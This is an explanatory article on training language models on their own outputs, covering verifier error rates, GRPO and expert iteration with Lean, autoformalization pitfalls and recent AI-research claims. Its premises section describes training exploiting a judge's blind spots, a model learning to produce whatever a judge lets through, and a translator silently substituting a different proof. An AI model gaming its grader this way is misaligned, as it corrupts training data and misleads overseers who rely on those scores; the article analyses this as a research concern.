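# Self-generated training data with and without a reliable verifier

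## The training loop, the verifier and the question

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, which developers adjust by training. Models were first trained on text that people wrote, and are increasingly trained on text that models wrote. Self-generated training data is output that a model produces and then learns from. A model can hardly teach itself what it does not know, but an outside check that separates its good answers from its bad ones adds information the model lacked, namely which of its guesses were right.

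In a self-training loop, which practitioners often call a flywheel, developers give the model a set of problems and sample many attempts at each. They keep the attempts that pass a filter and train the model on them. They then repeat the process with the new model, which may solve some problems the old one could not and so provide new training data for the next round.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of twenty. The chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, so a developer who samples 64 times and can recognise a correct answer will very probably get a solution to train on. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. Here pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%, and the purpose of the training loop is to raise pass@1 towards pass@64. Expert iteration, the form of the loop that theorem provers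 use, adds a search procedure to find solutions that the model rarely produces unaided. Without any filter, repeated rounds tend to degrade the model's quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse.

### The verifier and its errors

The loop therefore depends on its filter. A verifier, in the broad sense, is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an output. It may be a proof checker, a suite of tests for a piece of code, an experiment or another model. A reward model is a neural network trained to score responses, usually on people's preferences between pairs of them. A judge is a language model that grades another model's output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checks with a guarantee of soundness and calls learned or prompted graders "judges". The broad sense is more useful for examining how much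 of that guarantee a loop can do without.

Two numbers describe how a verifier errs. Its true positive rate, t, is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If a share g of the model's outputs is good, then among the accepted outputs the good share is

$$\frac{g\,t}{g\,t + (1-g)\,f}$$

The share of accepted outputs that are good exceeds g, the share before filtering, exactly when the true positive rate t is greater than the false positive rate f. (The difference t − f is called Youden's J; at zero, the verifier does no better than chance.) So any verifier that beats chance raises the share of good outputs, though perhaps not by enough to be useful. If 5% of a model's outputs are good and the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, only 32% of what it accepts is good. Cutting the false positive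 rate to 1% raises this to 83%. When good outputs are rare, which is when a model has the most to learn from the loop, false positives cause most of the harm to the data.

### From accepted outputs to a changed model

Developers can use a verdict to change the model in two main ways. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning, in which they adjust the model's parameters to make example responses to given prompts more probable. People normally write these responses, but *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) points out that good ones are hard to obtain in quantity. A self-training loop uses the model's own accepted outputs instead.

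The other way is reinforcement learning, which uses a score, called the reward, instead of example answers. The model responds, the verifier supplies a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the expected reward. REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these algorithms, scales the update for each sampled response by its reward minus a baseline, typically an estimate of the prompt's usual reward. If accepted responses get a reward of one, rejected responses get zero, and there is no baseline, the REINFORCE update is a step of fine-tuning on the accepted responses. With a baseline, the algorithm also makes rejected responses less probable.

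Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the variety in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. Much of it runs on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second network that is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

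$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the result is its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. As in PPO, a cap removes the incentive to move the probabilities far in a single update.

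If two of eight responses pass the check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about 2.6, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal, which is why developers need problems near the limit of the model's ability. The formula treats false successes the same as real ones. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that response gets the full advantage of 2.6. With a false positive rate of 10% and independent errors, the verifier accepts at least one wrong response in 57% of groups where all eight are wrong. Zhang and colleagues credit the group comparison with saving computation, but they also describe its estimates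 as prone to high variance and low accuracy, even without a faulty verifier.

### A proof and a claim about an optimizer

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The statement that a + b equals b + a for all natural numbers becomes a formal expression, and its proof becomes a construction in which every step must follow from fixed logical rules. A small program, the kernel, goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the whole. It does not matter how plausible the argument looks or what produced it. A model can generate ten thousand wild attempts, and if one of them passes, that one is a proof of the statement as written. (Whether the statement means what its author intended is a separate matter.)

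A typical claim in machine learning research is that a new optimizer is better than an old one. An optimizer is the rule by which training converts a model's errors into changes to its parameters. A program can train one model with each rule and report that the new rule led to a lower error. But that result covers only two training runs, and the claim is more general. The new rule might have done better because of a lucky random starting point, or because its inventor spent a week tuning it while the old one ran on default settings. Its advantage might disappear in a model ten times the size, or on other data. It might also need so much extra memory that nobody would want to use it. Researchers can test each of these possibilities, but every experiment takes computation and no finite number of them proves the claim, so a researcher, not a program, has to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

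The question is whether a training loop can run on these weaker verdicts, and the laboratories' own reports make it timely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

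All of these numbers are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI cautioned that part of its gain may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Anthropic's figure depends on a judge, as defined above. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had a separate Claude model rate how automated each kind of work was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

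A high share of AI-led work would not mean that the loop has closed, because a model can do a great deal of research without learning from a verdict on whether the research was any good. Anthropic does describe a feedback loop of sorts in a stock-market filing that Rai covered in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company said that Claude increasingly runs experiments and generates and processes training data, so that each version helps to build the next. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, the company wrote in its September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers find that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. This human review filters the work, but it is slow and expensive.

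### The case in five premises

Results so far suggest that the strength of the check matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated improvements follow this ranking, with self-training working in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrading elsewhere. Their observation is a reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison. Code and mathematics also offer huge stocks of problems and checks that take very few resources to run, so the pattern alone cannot show which of these advantages explains the improvement. It helps to consider them separately. The argument that machine learning research could support a loop like the one in theorem proving needs five premises.

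1. The filter accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. This is the condition t > f, and it is a bare minimum. A filter can satisfy it on average and still have a blind spot, a recurring kind of bad output that it accepts nearly every time. Training will tend to find it.

2. Machine learning research has such a filter. The candidates are the experiment itself, a judge that reads the idea or the paper, and a forecast of what the experiment would show. None settles a claim as Lean settles a theorem, so this premise depends on error rates that somebody has to measure.

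3. Problems and checks are cheap and plentiful enough. GRPO needs a whole group of checked responses for every prompt. If one check is a training run that occupies one processor for an hour, a single pass over 10,000 research problems with groups of eight takes 80,000 processor-hours, and a good part of that buys nothing if most groups fail outright. Somebody also has to find the 10,000 problems.

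4. What is measured tracks what is wanted. A filter can report a metric with perfect accuracy and the metric can still be the wrong one. A lower error after a short run on a small model is easy to score; what researchers want is a method that holds up at full size and in other people's hands. Over-optimization is the name for what happens when training drives the score up while the quality it stood for stalls or falls.

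5. The loop keeps exploring, and the filter stays sound as the model changes. Training on accepted outputs makes the next round's outputs resemble them, so pass@1 can rise while pass@k stands still or drops, and a research loop that proposes the same few ideas over and over has stopped doing research. The filter can go stale as well. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whatever model wrote the proof, but a judge's error rates are facts about the outputs on which somebody measured them, and the tenth model in a loop has had nine rounds of practice at producing whatever the judge lets through.

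## Expert iteration with a proof checker

Expert iteration on theorems requires a pool of formal statements but no proofs, since the model searches for those itself. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI ran this loop with Lean as the checker, in enough detail to follow one round from start to finish.

### One round, step by step

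The pool contained about 25,000 statements from mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The model was small, with 774 million parameters, and had already learned from the library's human-written proofs. In each round, it made one attempt at every statement.

Each attempt at a proof is a search. At each step there is a goal, a statement still to be proved, and the model proposes a tactic, a command that either closes the goal or replaces it with other goals. A good tactic often requires some invention. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) gives an example from Metamath, a proof language with very small steps. One way to prove that 3 + 2 = 5 is to go through a middle term, 4 + 1, which the prover has to come up with. That leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. Infinitely many expressions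 could be the middle term and no mechanical rule is likely to pick the right one, but a language model can guess it.

The search program picks an open goal, samples eight tactics from the model, runs them in Lean and adds any new goals that result to a tree. It does this up to 512 times, so one search can try about 4,000 tactics. The same model also estimates how long a proof of each goal would be, and the program gives priority to goals with short estimates. The search succeeds when some combination of tactics leaves no open goals and Lean accepts the resulting proof.

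The program then converts the successful searches into training examples, with a goal as the prompt and the tactic that worked as the response. It removes duplicates across all rounds so far, which Polu and colleagues found important for keeping the loop stable. Otherwise, an easy theorem that the model proves in every round would keep adding the same steps to the data.

Later systems also filter out new material that is easy. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL ...*, measure how predictable each successful tactic was to the model. They drop the most predictable tactics, which the model has nothing left to learn from, and the most surprising ones, which on inspection were often needlessly complicated and rarely brilliant. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, filter whole theorems. They designed an automatic tactic for this purpose,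 ran it on 518,000 theorems and removed those it could prove, which left 307,000.

Retraining closes the round. Polu and colleagues go back to the same starting model each time and fine-tune it in a single pass over the human proofs and everything that the loop has found so far. The data therefore carry over from round to round, while the parameters do not. The new model takes over the search, and the next round begins. Over eight rounds, pass@1 on mathlib statements outside the pool rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. (One attempt here means one whole search.)

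The same computation could instead have gone to longer searches with the old model. To test this, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that skipped the retraining. At equal computation, the loop with retraining solved far more statements, so the improvement came from learning and not just from extra search.

### What the kernel's verdict is worth

Nobody can vouch for much of the code in a theorem prover, including the language model, the search program and the tactics, some of which are complex programs. None of it has to be correct, because the kernel checks the finished proof. A wrong proof gets through only if the kernel has a mistake, which is less likely when the kernel is small. A Metamath checker takes several hundred lines of code, according to Polu and Sutskever, which is short enough for people to read in full. Their prover could also export its proofs in Metamath's standard format,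 so that someone else's checker could verify them again.

This matters so much because successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a correct proof and the verifier accepts all of those. If it also accepted one in a thousand of the wrong attempts, then by the formula given earlier about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A human referee with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be a marvel, but for expert iteration on hard problems that rate would be ruinous. With a rate of practically zero, the accepted proofs are sound however rare they are. (They prove the statements as written, of course, and a mistranslated statement can make a sound proof worthless.)

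Developers learn much less from a rejection. It shows that the attempt is not a proof, but the idea behind it may have been fine. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) counts the error messages from one prover's failed proofs on a set of competition problems. About 16% were for an unknown identifier, a name that Lean did not recognise at that point in the proof. Some of those proofs may have needed only a small repair.

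Failure to find a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. The statement may be true but too hard for the model, or just out of reach of a search that stopped after 512 steps. Showing that it is false requires a proof of its negation. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, searches for a proof or a disproof of each problem, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), so a false statement can still provide a training example.

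### When the loop grows and when it stalls

Progress in expert iteration depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a model can prove each of 10,000 statements in 1% of its attempts, and it gets 64 attempts at each. Its chance of proving a given statement at least once is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, so it proves about 4,700 statements in that round. If training on those proofs raises the success rate to 3% per attempt, the model proves 86% of the 10,000 statements in the next round.

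The loop stalls on much harder statements, even though the checker is just as reliable. If the success rate is 1 in 100,000 on each of 10,000 statements, the same 64 attempts at each, 640,000 in all, will produce about six proofs. Even if training raised the rate tenfold, the next round would solve only about 64 statements. At the original rate, an even chance of proving one particular statement takes roughly 69,000 attempts.

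More sampling does not help much in this situation. Compile to Compress tests an 8-billion-parameter prover from the Kimina family on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a university mathematics competition. The prover solved 10 problems whether it had 64, 128 or 256 attempts per problem.

A loop can therefore reach hard statements only by way of easier ones, so the pool must not have large gaps in difficulty. Polu and colleagues tested this with inequalities that a program generated at various levels of difficulty. When the difficulty varied enough, the loop solved progressively harder problems without anyone supplying proofs or ordering the problems. A game-playing program that trains against a copy of itself gets this gradual increase in difficulty automatically, because its opponent improves at the same pace. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the prover's ability, so the developers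 have to provide a range of problems.

### From GPT-f to provers with millions of problems

This line of work began with GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever's Metamath prover. It learned from about 38,000 human proofs and proved 56.22% of the held-out test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. Polu and Sutskever also trained GPT-f on its own searches to improve its choice of which goals to pursue, which raised its score. They concluded that a prover could keep training on its own proofs, as OpenAI's did two years later.

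One GPT-f evaluation ran four searches on each of about 1,000 theorems and took around 1,000 GPU-hours, or about one GPU-hour per theorem. Most of that time went to generating tactics, hundreds of text fragments at a time, and little went to checking them. In a machine learning experiment, checking an idea usually takes most of the compute and generating it takes little.

AlphaProof applied the idea on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind used another model to translate about a million informal problems into Lean, then trained AlphaProof on the resulting statements over several weeks. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. A Japanese press summary from Nature Asia (2025) gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, or about 80 per problem if they all came from the same million problems.

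At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof kept training during the contest by generating variations of the problem at hand and learning from the proofs it found for them until it could solve the original. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and an English summary from Nature Asia (2025) mentions limitations on other kinds of hard problem.

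Other groups have since built large loops and released details. *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Goedel-Prover used a sequence of provers, each trained on the proofs that earlier ones had found, and accumulated proofs of more than 800,000 machine-translated statements. BFS-Prover-V2, from Xin and colleagues at ByteDance, has a pool of about 3 million translated problems and runs about 10 million tree searches in a single round. This averages only about three searches per problem, so the scale comes from the size of the pool rather than from many attempts at each theorem.

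The usual benchmark for these systems is miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal languages. Polu and colleagues' model began expert iteration with a pass@1 of 28.5% on the validation half. Goedel-Prover exceeded 60% on the test half with 32 attempts per problem. In September 2025, BFS-Prover-V2 reached 95.1%, and Xin and colleagues listed ByteDance's Seed-Prover at 99.6%, or all but one of the 244 problems.

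These scores slightly overstate what the loop achieved, because they come from very different numbers of attempts and some of the credit belongs to other models. The largest BFS-Prover-V2 model scored 86.1% by itself and 95.1% when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that the loop did not train, broke each problem into smaller steps for it. BFS-Prover-V2 also proved 41.4% of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, even though its training pool consisted mainly of school competition problems. That result is better evidence of general learning than a nearly perfect score on the kind of problem it trained on.

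### Where the problems come from

Formal statements are easier to produce than formal proofs, because a translator only has to write down what is to be proved. They come mainly from autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal problems. Xin and colleagues used general-purpose models to translate, and gave the models Lean's error messages when a translation was not valid code. But a large pool of statements soon contains many of the wrong difficulty. In *Spark-Prover-X1*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) produced more than 4 million statements this way, and their provers could solve only about half.

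Developers can focus the search on problems the prover has some chance of solving. InternLM2.5-StepProver, another system that Zimmer and colleagues describe, does this by training a critic to pick out the easier problems among those still unsolved. This helps the prover work through the existing problems in a sensible order, but it does not add new ones.

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), introduced by Dong and Ma in 2025 and summarised by Zimmer and colleagues, generates new statements during training. One model, the conjecturer, proposes statements, and another, the prover, attempts them along with the original training theorems. The prover trains on its successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains on those of its statements that the prover barely managed to prove. A statement the prover proves at nearly every attempt is too easy, and one it never proves may be false or too hard for the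 prover. In the arithmetic above, the conjecturer learns to propose statements with success rates like 1%, so its statements get harder as the prover improves.

The checker provides the signal for both models, since counting its verdicts also measures how hard a statement is for the current prover. Zimmer and colleagues' claim that this allows indefinite self-improvement without outside data seems too strong, because Lean can certify that a conjecture is true and that the prover found it difficult, but not that it has anything to do with mathematics people care about. Some difficult true statements are just long and ugly. STP trains on the original theorems in parallel, so human problems still set part of its direction.

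### Plateaus

Progress slows even with millions of problems, partly because the pool is fixed. In the example above, tripling the success rate from 1% to 3% adds almost 40 percentage points to the share of statements solved. Tripling it again to 9% adds only 14 points, because few statements are left to solve.

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) started from the 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 and trained it on optimization theory, the mathematics of finding minima and maxima. On their 400-problem test set, two rounds of expert iteration raised pass@1 from 13.25% to 28.75% and pass@32 from 32% to 50%. Gains shrank after the first round. Li and colleagues suggest that the loop quickly learns to solve easy and moderate problems, leaving long proofs in which a single mistake makes the whole proof fail.

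Before running the loop, the researchers tried the more obvious method of fine-tuning the model on formal versions of two textbooks. This made it worse at proving theorems, even though every example was a valid step. The textbook proofs had a different style, and the model learned to propose tactics that were valid but didn't help complete a proof. Its results improved when it was trained on proofs it had found itself, including proofs of statements from the same books. So self-generated proofs can be better training data than proofs from elsewhere, because they consist of steps that the model can find and use.

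That advantage wears off, and Xin and colleagues attribute their plateaus to this. Over many rounds, they write, their prover settled into a style, became very good at certain kinds of proof and stopped finding others. When the score levelled off, they had the current model solve all the old problems again, which often produced shorter and more direct proofs. They kept only the most informative steps and trained a new model on them from the general starting point. The new model's score dropped at first, then recovered and passed the old peak.

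The evidence for this remedy is the curve of one long training run in which they also switched to a larger model, so it is hard to tell how much the resets contributed. Separate evidence supports replacing old proofs with shorter ones. A kernel accepts any correct proof, however clumsy, and Seed-Prover's proof of one Olympiad problem ran to 4,357 lines. Gu and colleagues trained one model on such machine-written proofs and another on shortened versions, and the second did about 2% better on miniF2F.

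### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning on the same checker

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also use Lean's proof checks, and it is closely related to expert iteration. As explained earlier, fine-tuning on accepted outputs is REINFORCE without a baseline, and Xin and colleagues call their own expert iteration a form of reinforcement learning. In practice, the two methods differ in how long they keep successful outputs and what they do with failed ones.

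Expert iteration stores the correct proofs it finds, so a proof that turned up once in 10,000 attempts in the first round can stay in the data for every later round. An algorithm such as GRPO normally uses a batch of attempts for an update and then samples new ones. It can also learn from a correct proof only if one occurs within a small group of attempts. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, only 8% of groups of eight contain a correct proof, and the other 92% provide no training signal. Making 64 attempts per statement at the same rate finds a proof for 47% of statements.

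When a group contains a success, GRPO learns more from the group than plain expert iteration does, because it also makes the seven failures less probable, while expert iteration ignores them. But the penalty is crude, since a nearly complete proof with one wrong name gets the same negative score as gibberish.

Gu and colleagues compared expert iteration with reinforcement learning, using Lean as the checker, but the task was to shorten proofs rather than find them. They took a model that had been through two rounds of expert iteration, gave one copy a third round, and trained another with reinforcement learning using a variant of GRPO. The reward was the fraction by which the model shortened a proof, or zero if the new proof was invalid or longer. On miniF2F proofs, the reinforcement learning model removed an average of 63.6% of the length in a single attempt, compared with 49.0% for expert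 iteration. With the best of 32 attempts, expert iteration did slightly better, removing 72.3% compared with 70.9%. On the longer PutnamBench proofs, reinforcement learning removed 14.9% with one attempt and 21.1% with 32, while expert iteration removed 8.2% and 26.3%.

Reinforcement learning thus made the typical attempt better but the attempts less varied. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a finished product, but it is more worrying in a loop that must find new proofs, because the next round's data come from the best of many attempts. A sensible compromise is to leave reinforcement learning until the end. Zhou and colleagues do this, running a single round of GRPO on difficult problems after expert iteration has finished.

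### Getting something out of failed attempts

Expert iteration can also use failures as training data, and Polu and colleagues used some of them. A successful search usually visits goals that it never proves, and they trained the model to predict that these goals would need very long proofs, so that later searches would avoid them. They accepted that some of the labels were wrong, since the search may have ended before it could prove a provable goal.

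OptProver uses failed branches to train the model's choice of tactics directly. At each goal on a successful path, Li and colleagues pair the tactic that led to the proof with one that did not, and train the model to prefer the former. The rejected tactics include steps that Lean accepts but that don't lead to a proof. One of their examples is an inequality about a sum of terms of the form u log(u/v) − u + v, none of which is negative. One tactic splits off the v terms into a separate sum. The step is valid and the separated sum is easy to handle, but the remaining sum can be negative, so the proof can no longer succeed. Training on such pairs raised pass@1 from 28.75% to 37.75% and pass@32 from 50% to 55.25%, without new proofs from further rounds.

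Compile to Compress trains a model to repair failed proofs. Each prompt contains a failed proof and Lean's error messages, and the response is a correct proof of the same statement. This works partly because the same errors recur. On miniF2F, three kinds of message made up more than half of the total, so a repair learned on one theorem can apply to many others. In later rounds, the model tries to repair its own latest mistakes, and the successful repairs become new training data.

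All of these methods need at least one successful proof of a statement. When there is none, the remaining option is to split the statement into smaller ones. Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prover Agent* why this can help so much. If a proof has m parts and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, then a complete attempt succeeds with probability pᵐ, and the model needs 1/pᵐ attempts on average. With ten parts and a 32% chance on each, it succeeds about once in 90,000 attempts, which is the hopeless case described earlier. If it instead proves five lemmas of two parts each and keeps each one once Lean accepts it, a lemma takes about ten attempts and all five take about fifty, plus the work of combining them.

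In real proofs, the parts depend on one another and someone has to find the right lemmas. Zhou and colleagues have a language model draft a plan for each unsolved theorem and write the intermediate steps as Lean statements. Zimmer and colleagues reward their search for each such step it proves, so it gets feedback before the whole proof is complete. Lean can fully certify each lemma even if the theorem remains unproved, but the model still has to predict whether the lemma will help prove the theorem.

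## What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A theorem worth training on needs three properties. Its proof has to be valid, so that every step follows from the rules. Its formal statement has to be faithful, so that it matches what the person who posed the problem meant. The theorem should also have some value, because it is new, helps prove other things, or answers a question somebody had. Lean's kernel checks validity, but not fidelity or value.

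### Unfaithful translations

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. In formal terms, for every n there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime:

$$\forall n\;\exists p:\; p>n \;\wedge\; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}$$

Suppose a translator writes "if … then" where it should have written "and":

$$\forall n\;\exists p:\; p>n \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}$$

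Setting p = 0 proves this version in one line. Zero is never greater than a natural number n, so the condition fails and the implication holds automatically. Lean would correctly accept the proof, since the statement is true. Lean's conventions can cause similar mistranslations. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a translator that picks the wrong type of number can change a problem's meaning without causing an error message.

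Developers can catch some bad translations mechanically. A prover can look for disproofs, as AlphaProof does, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. The automatic tactic that Gu and colleagues use to discard easy theorems might also remove the broken twin prime statement. But these checks only find translations that are false, contradictory or trivial. Catching a sensible theorem that differs from the original problem requires comparing the two meanings, and in large pools a judge usually does this. Zhou and colleagues have Lean check that each translation is valid code, then have an 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, check that it matches the original problem. Their translator trains on the translations that pass, and from the second round on it helps produce them. So their theorem-proving system contains another self-training loop, whose filter includes a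 judge.

Zhou and colleagues report an average pass rate of 68.57% for this translator over several test sets, and 78.85% on the undergraduate problems of ProofNet. A pass rate measures how often translations satisfy a check, but the error rate that matters here is the share of accepted translations that are unfaithful. People who can read both languages would have to review a random sample of them to measure it.

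A low error rate in the pool can become a high one among the proofs, because a mistranslation that makes a statement trivial also makes it easier to prove. Suppose a translator gets 700 of 1,000 problems right, and a judge accepts 90% of the faithful translations and 20% of the unfaithful ones. The pool then has 630 faithful statements and 60 unfaithful ones, an error rate of 9%. If the prover can prove 10% of the faithful statements and half of the unfaithful ones, it produces 63 faithful proofs and 30 unfaithful ones, an error rate of 32%.

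A proof of the wrong statement is useless to someone who wants to know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, but it is probably less of a problem for training. Its steps are still valid, so a model can learn from them, though it learns little from a trivial proof. A prover that is often given contradictory hypotheses may also learn to look for the contradiction first.

### Translating a whole argument

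Mathematicians also use autoformalization to check arguments written in ordinary language. The translated proof can be unfaithful to the original even if the statement is translated correctly. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which verified the theorem but not the argument they had submitted.

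Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published Lean code with the paper. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but the proof in the paper still needs ordinary refereeing.

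Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. Their result concerns the worst case over all mathematical texts, with every ambiguity that ordinary language allows, so it doesn't show how often a translator fails on typical texts. Recent progress suggests that this failure rate is falling quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the results were "riddled with errors". In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. By November, the startup Axiom Math had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96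 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

People can trust such a result without reading 13 million lines. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so an expert can check that line and the definitions behind it and let the kernel check the proof. That works for one famous theorem but not for a textbook, where every definition and lemma has to match the original, or for a training pool of several million statements. On the public leaderboard that Lean hosts for AI formalization, people likewise review each new problem before adding it, and a program verifies the solutions.

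A theorem can also be formalized faithfully and still fall short of what was announced. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. Proving this is part of another prize problem. A committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page manuscript private, then released it with assessments. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post, Peter Woit of Columbia University writes that the assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Supporters had said that those claims amount to half of the prize problem, and Woit argues that they do not. He also points out that one construction, which OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, has no Higgs field. Woit is a harsh critic and the assessments are incomplete, but a proof checker cannot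 resolve his objection, because it concerns what the theorem means for physics.

### Scoring a conjecture

A system that invents its own statements needs a score to decide which ones to keep. If the score measures only provability, the easiest way to raise it is to propose endless trivial statements like 3817 + 2 = 3819. The prover soon succeeds at every attempt and stops learning.

The usual remedy is to measure how hard a statement is to prove. STP, described earlier, rewards conjectures that the prover can only just prove. Proof length is a cruder measure of difficulty that needs no prover. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to grade 4,937 statements from machine learning theory, of which 3,924 have one-line proofs. But length depends on the writer's style and the available tactics. Yang and colleagues note that people writing Lean often chain several tactics on one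 line.

Novelty is easy to score only in a narrow sense. Zhou and colleagues represent each problem's content as a list of numbers and keep only one of any two problems whose lists are more than 90% similar. This removes near-copies within a collection, but it can't show whether a theorem is new to mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions that were already published. The website that listed the problems used "open" for any problem whose solution its owner didn't know.

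Usefulness is even harder to check, because it depends on what else people want to prove. Yang and colleagues get around this by taking their statements from proofs that people wrote. One is, roughly, that a positive number times a distance is not negative. Nobody would publish that on its own, but someone needed it for a proof about gradients, which are central to optimization. A system that generates its own conjectures has no human proofs to take them from. It could test whether a new lemma shortens other proofs, but someone would have to choose which theorems to test it on.

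### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Some manuscripts run to 200 pages, so an expert may need far longer to check one than the model took to write it.

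Lean could close that gap, but it covers less than half of the October release. OpenAI formalized the proofs in its August paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. In October it warned that some unformalized results could contain errors. About a third of the October results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. By late November, about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the increase, but the two figures may also count different things.

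A family can contain a formal proof that doesn't cover its main result. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems. Nineteen were initially labeled as having a formalization of the main result, some after only partial inspection. In five others, the Lean code covered only a companion result. Xie didn't compile any of the code.

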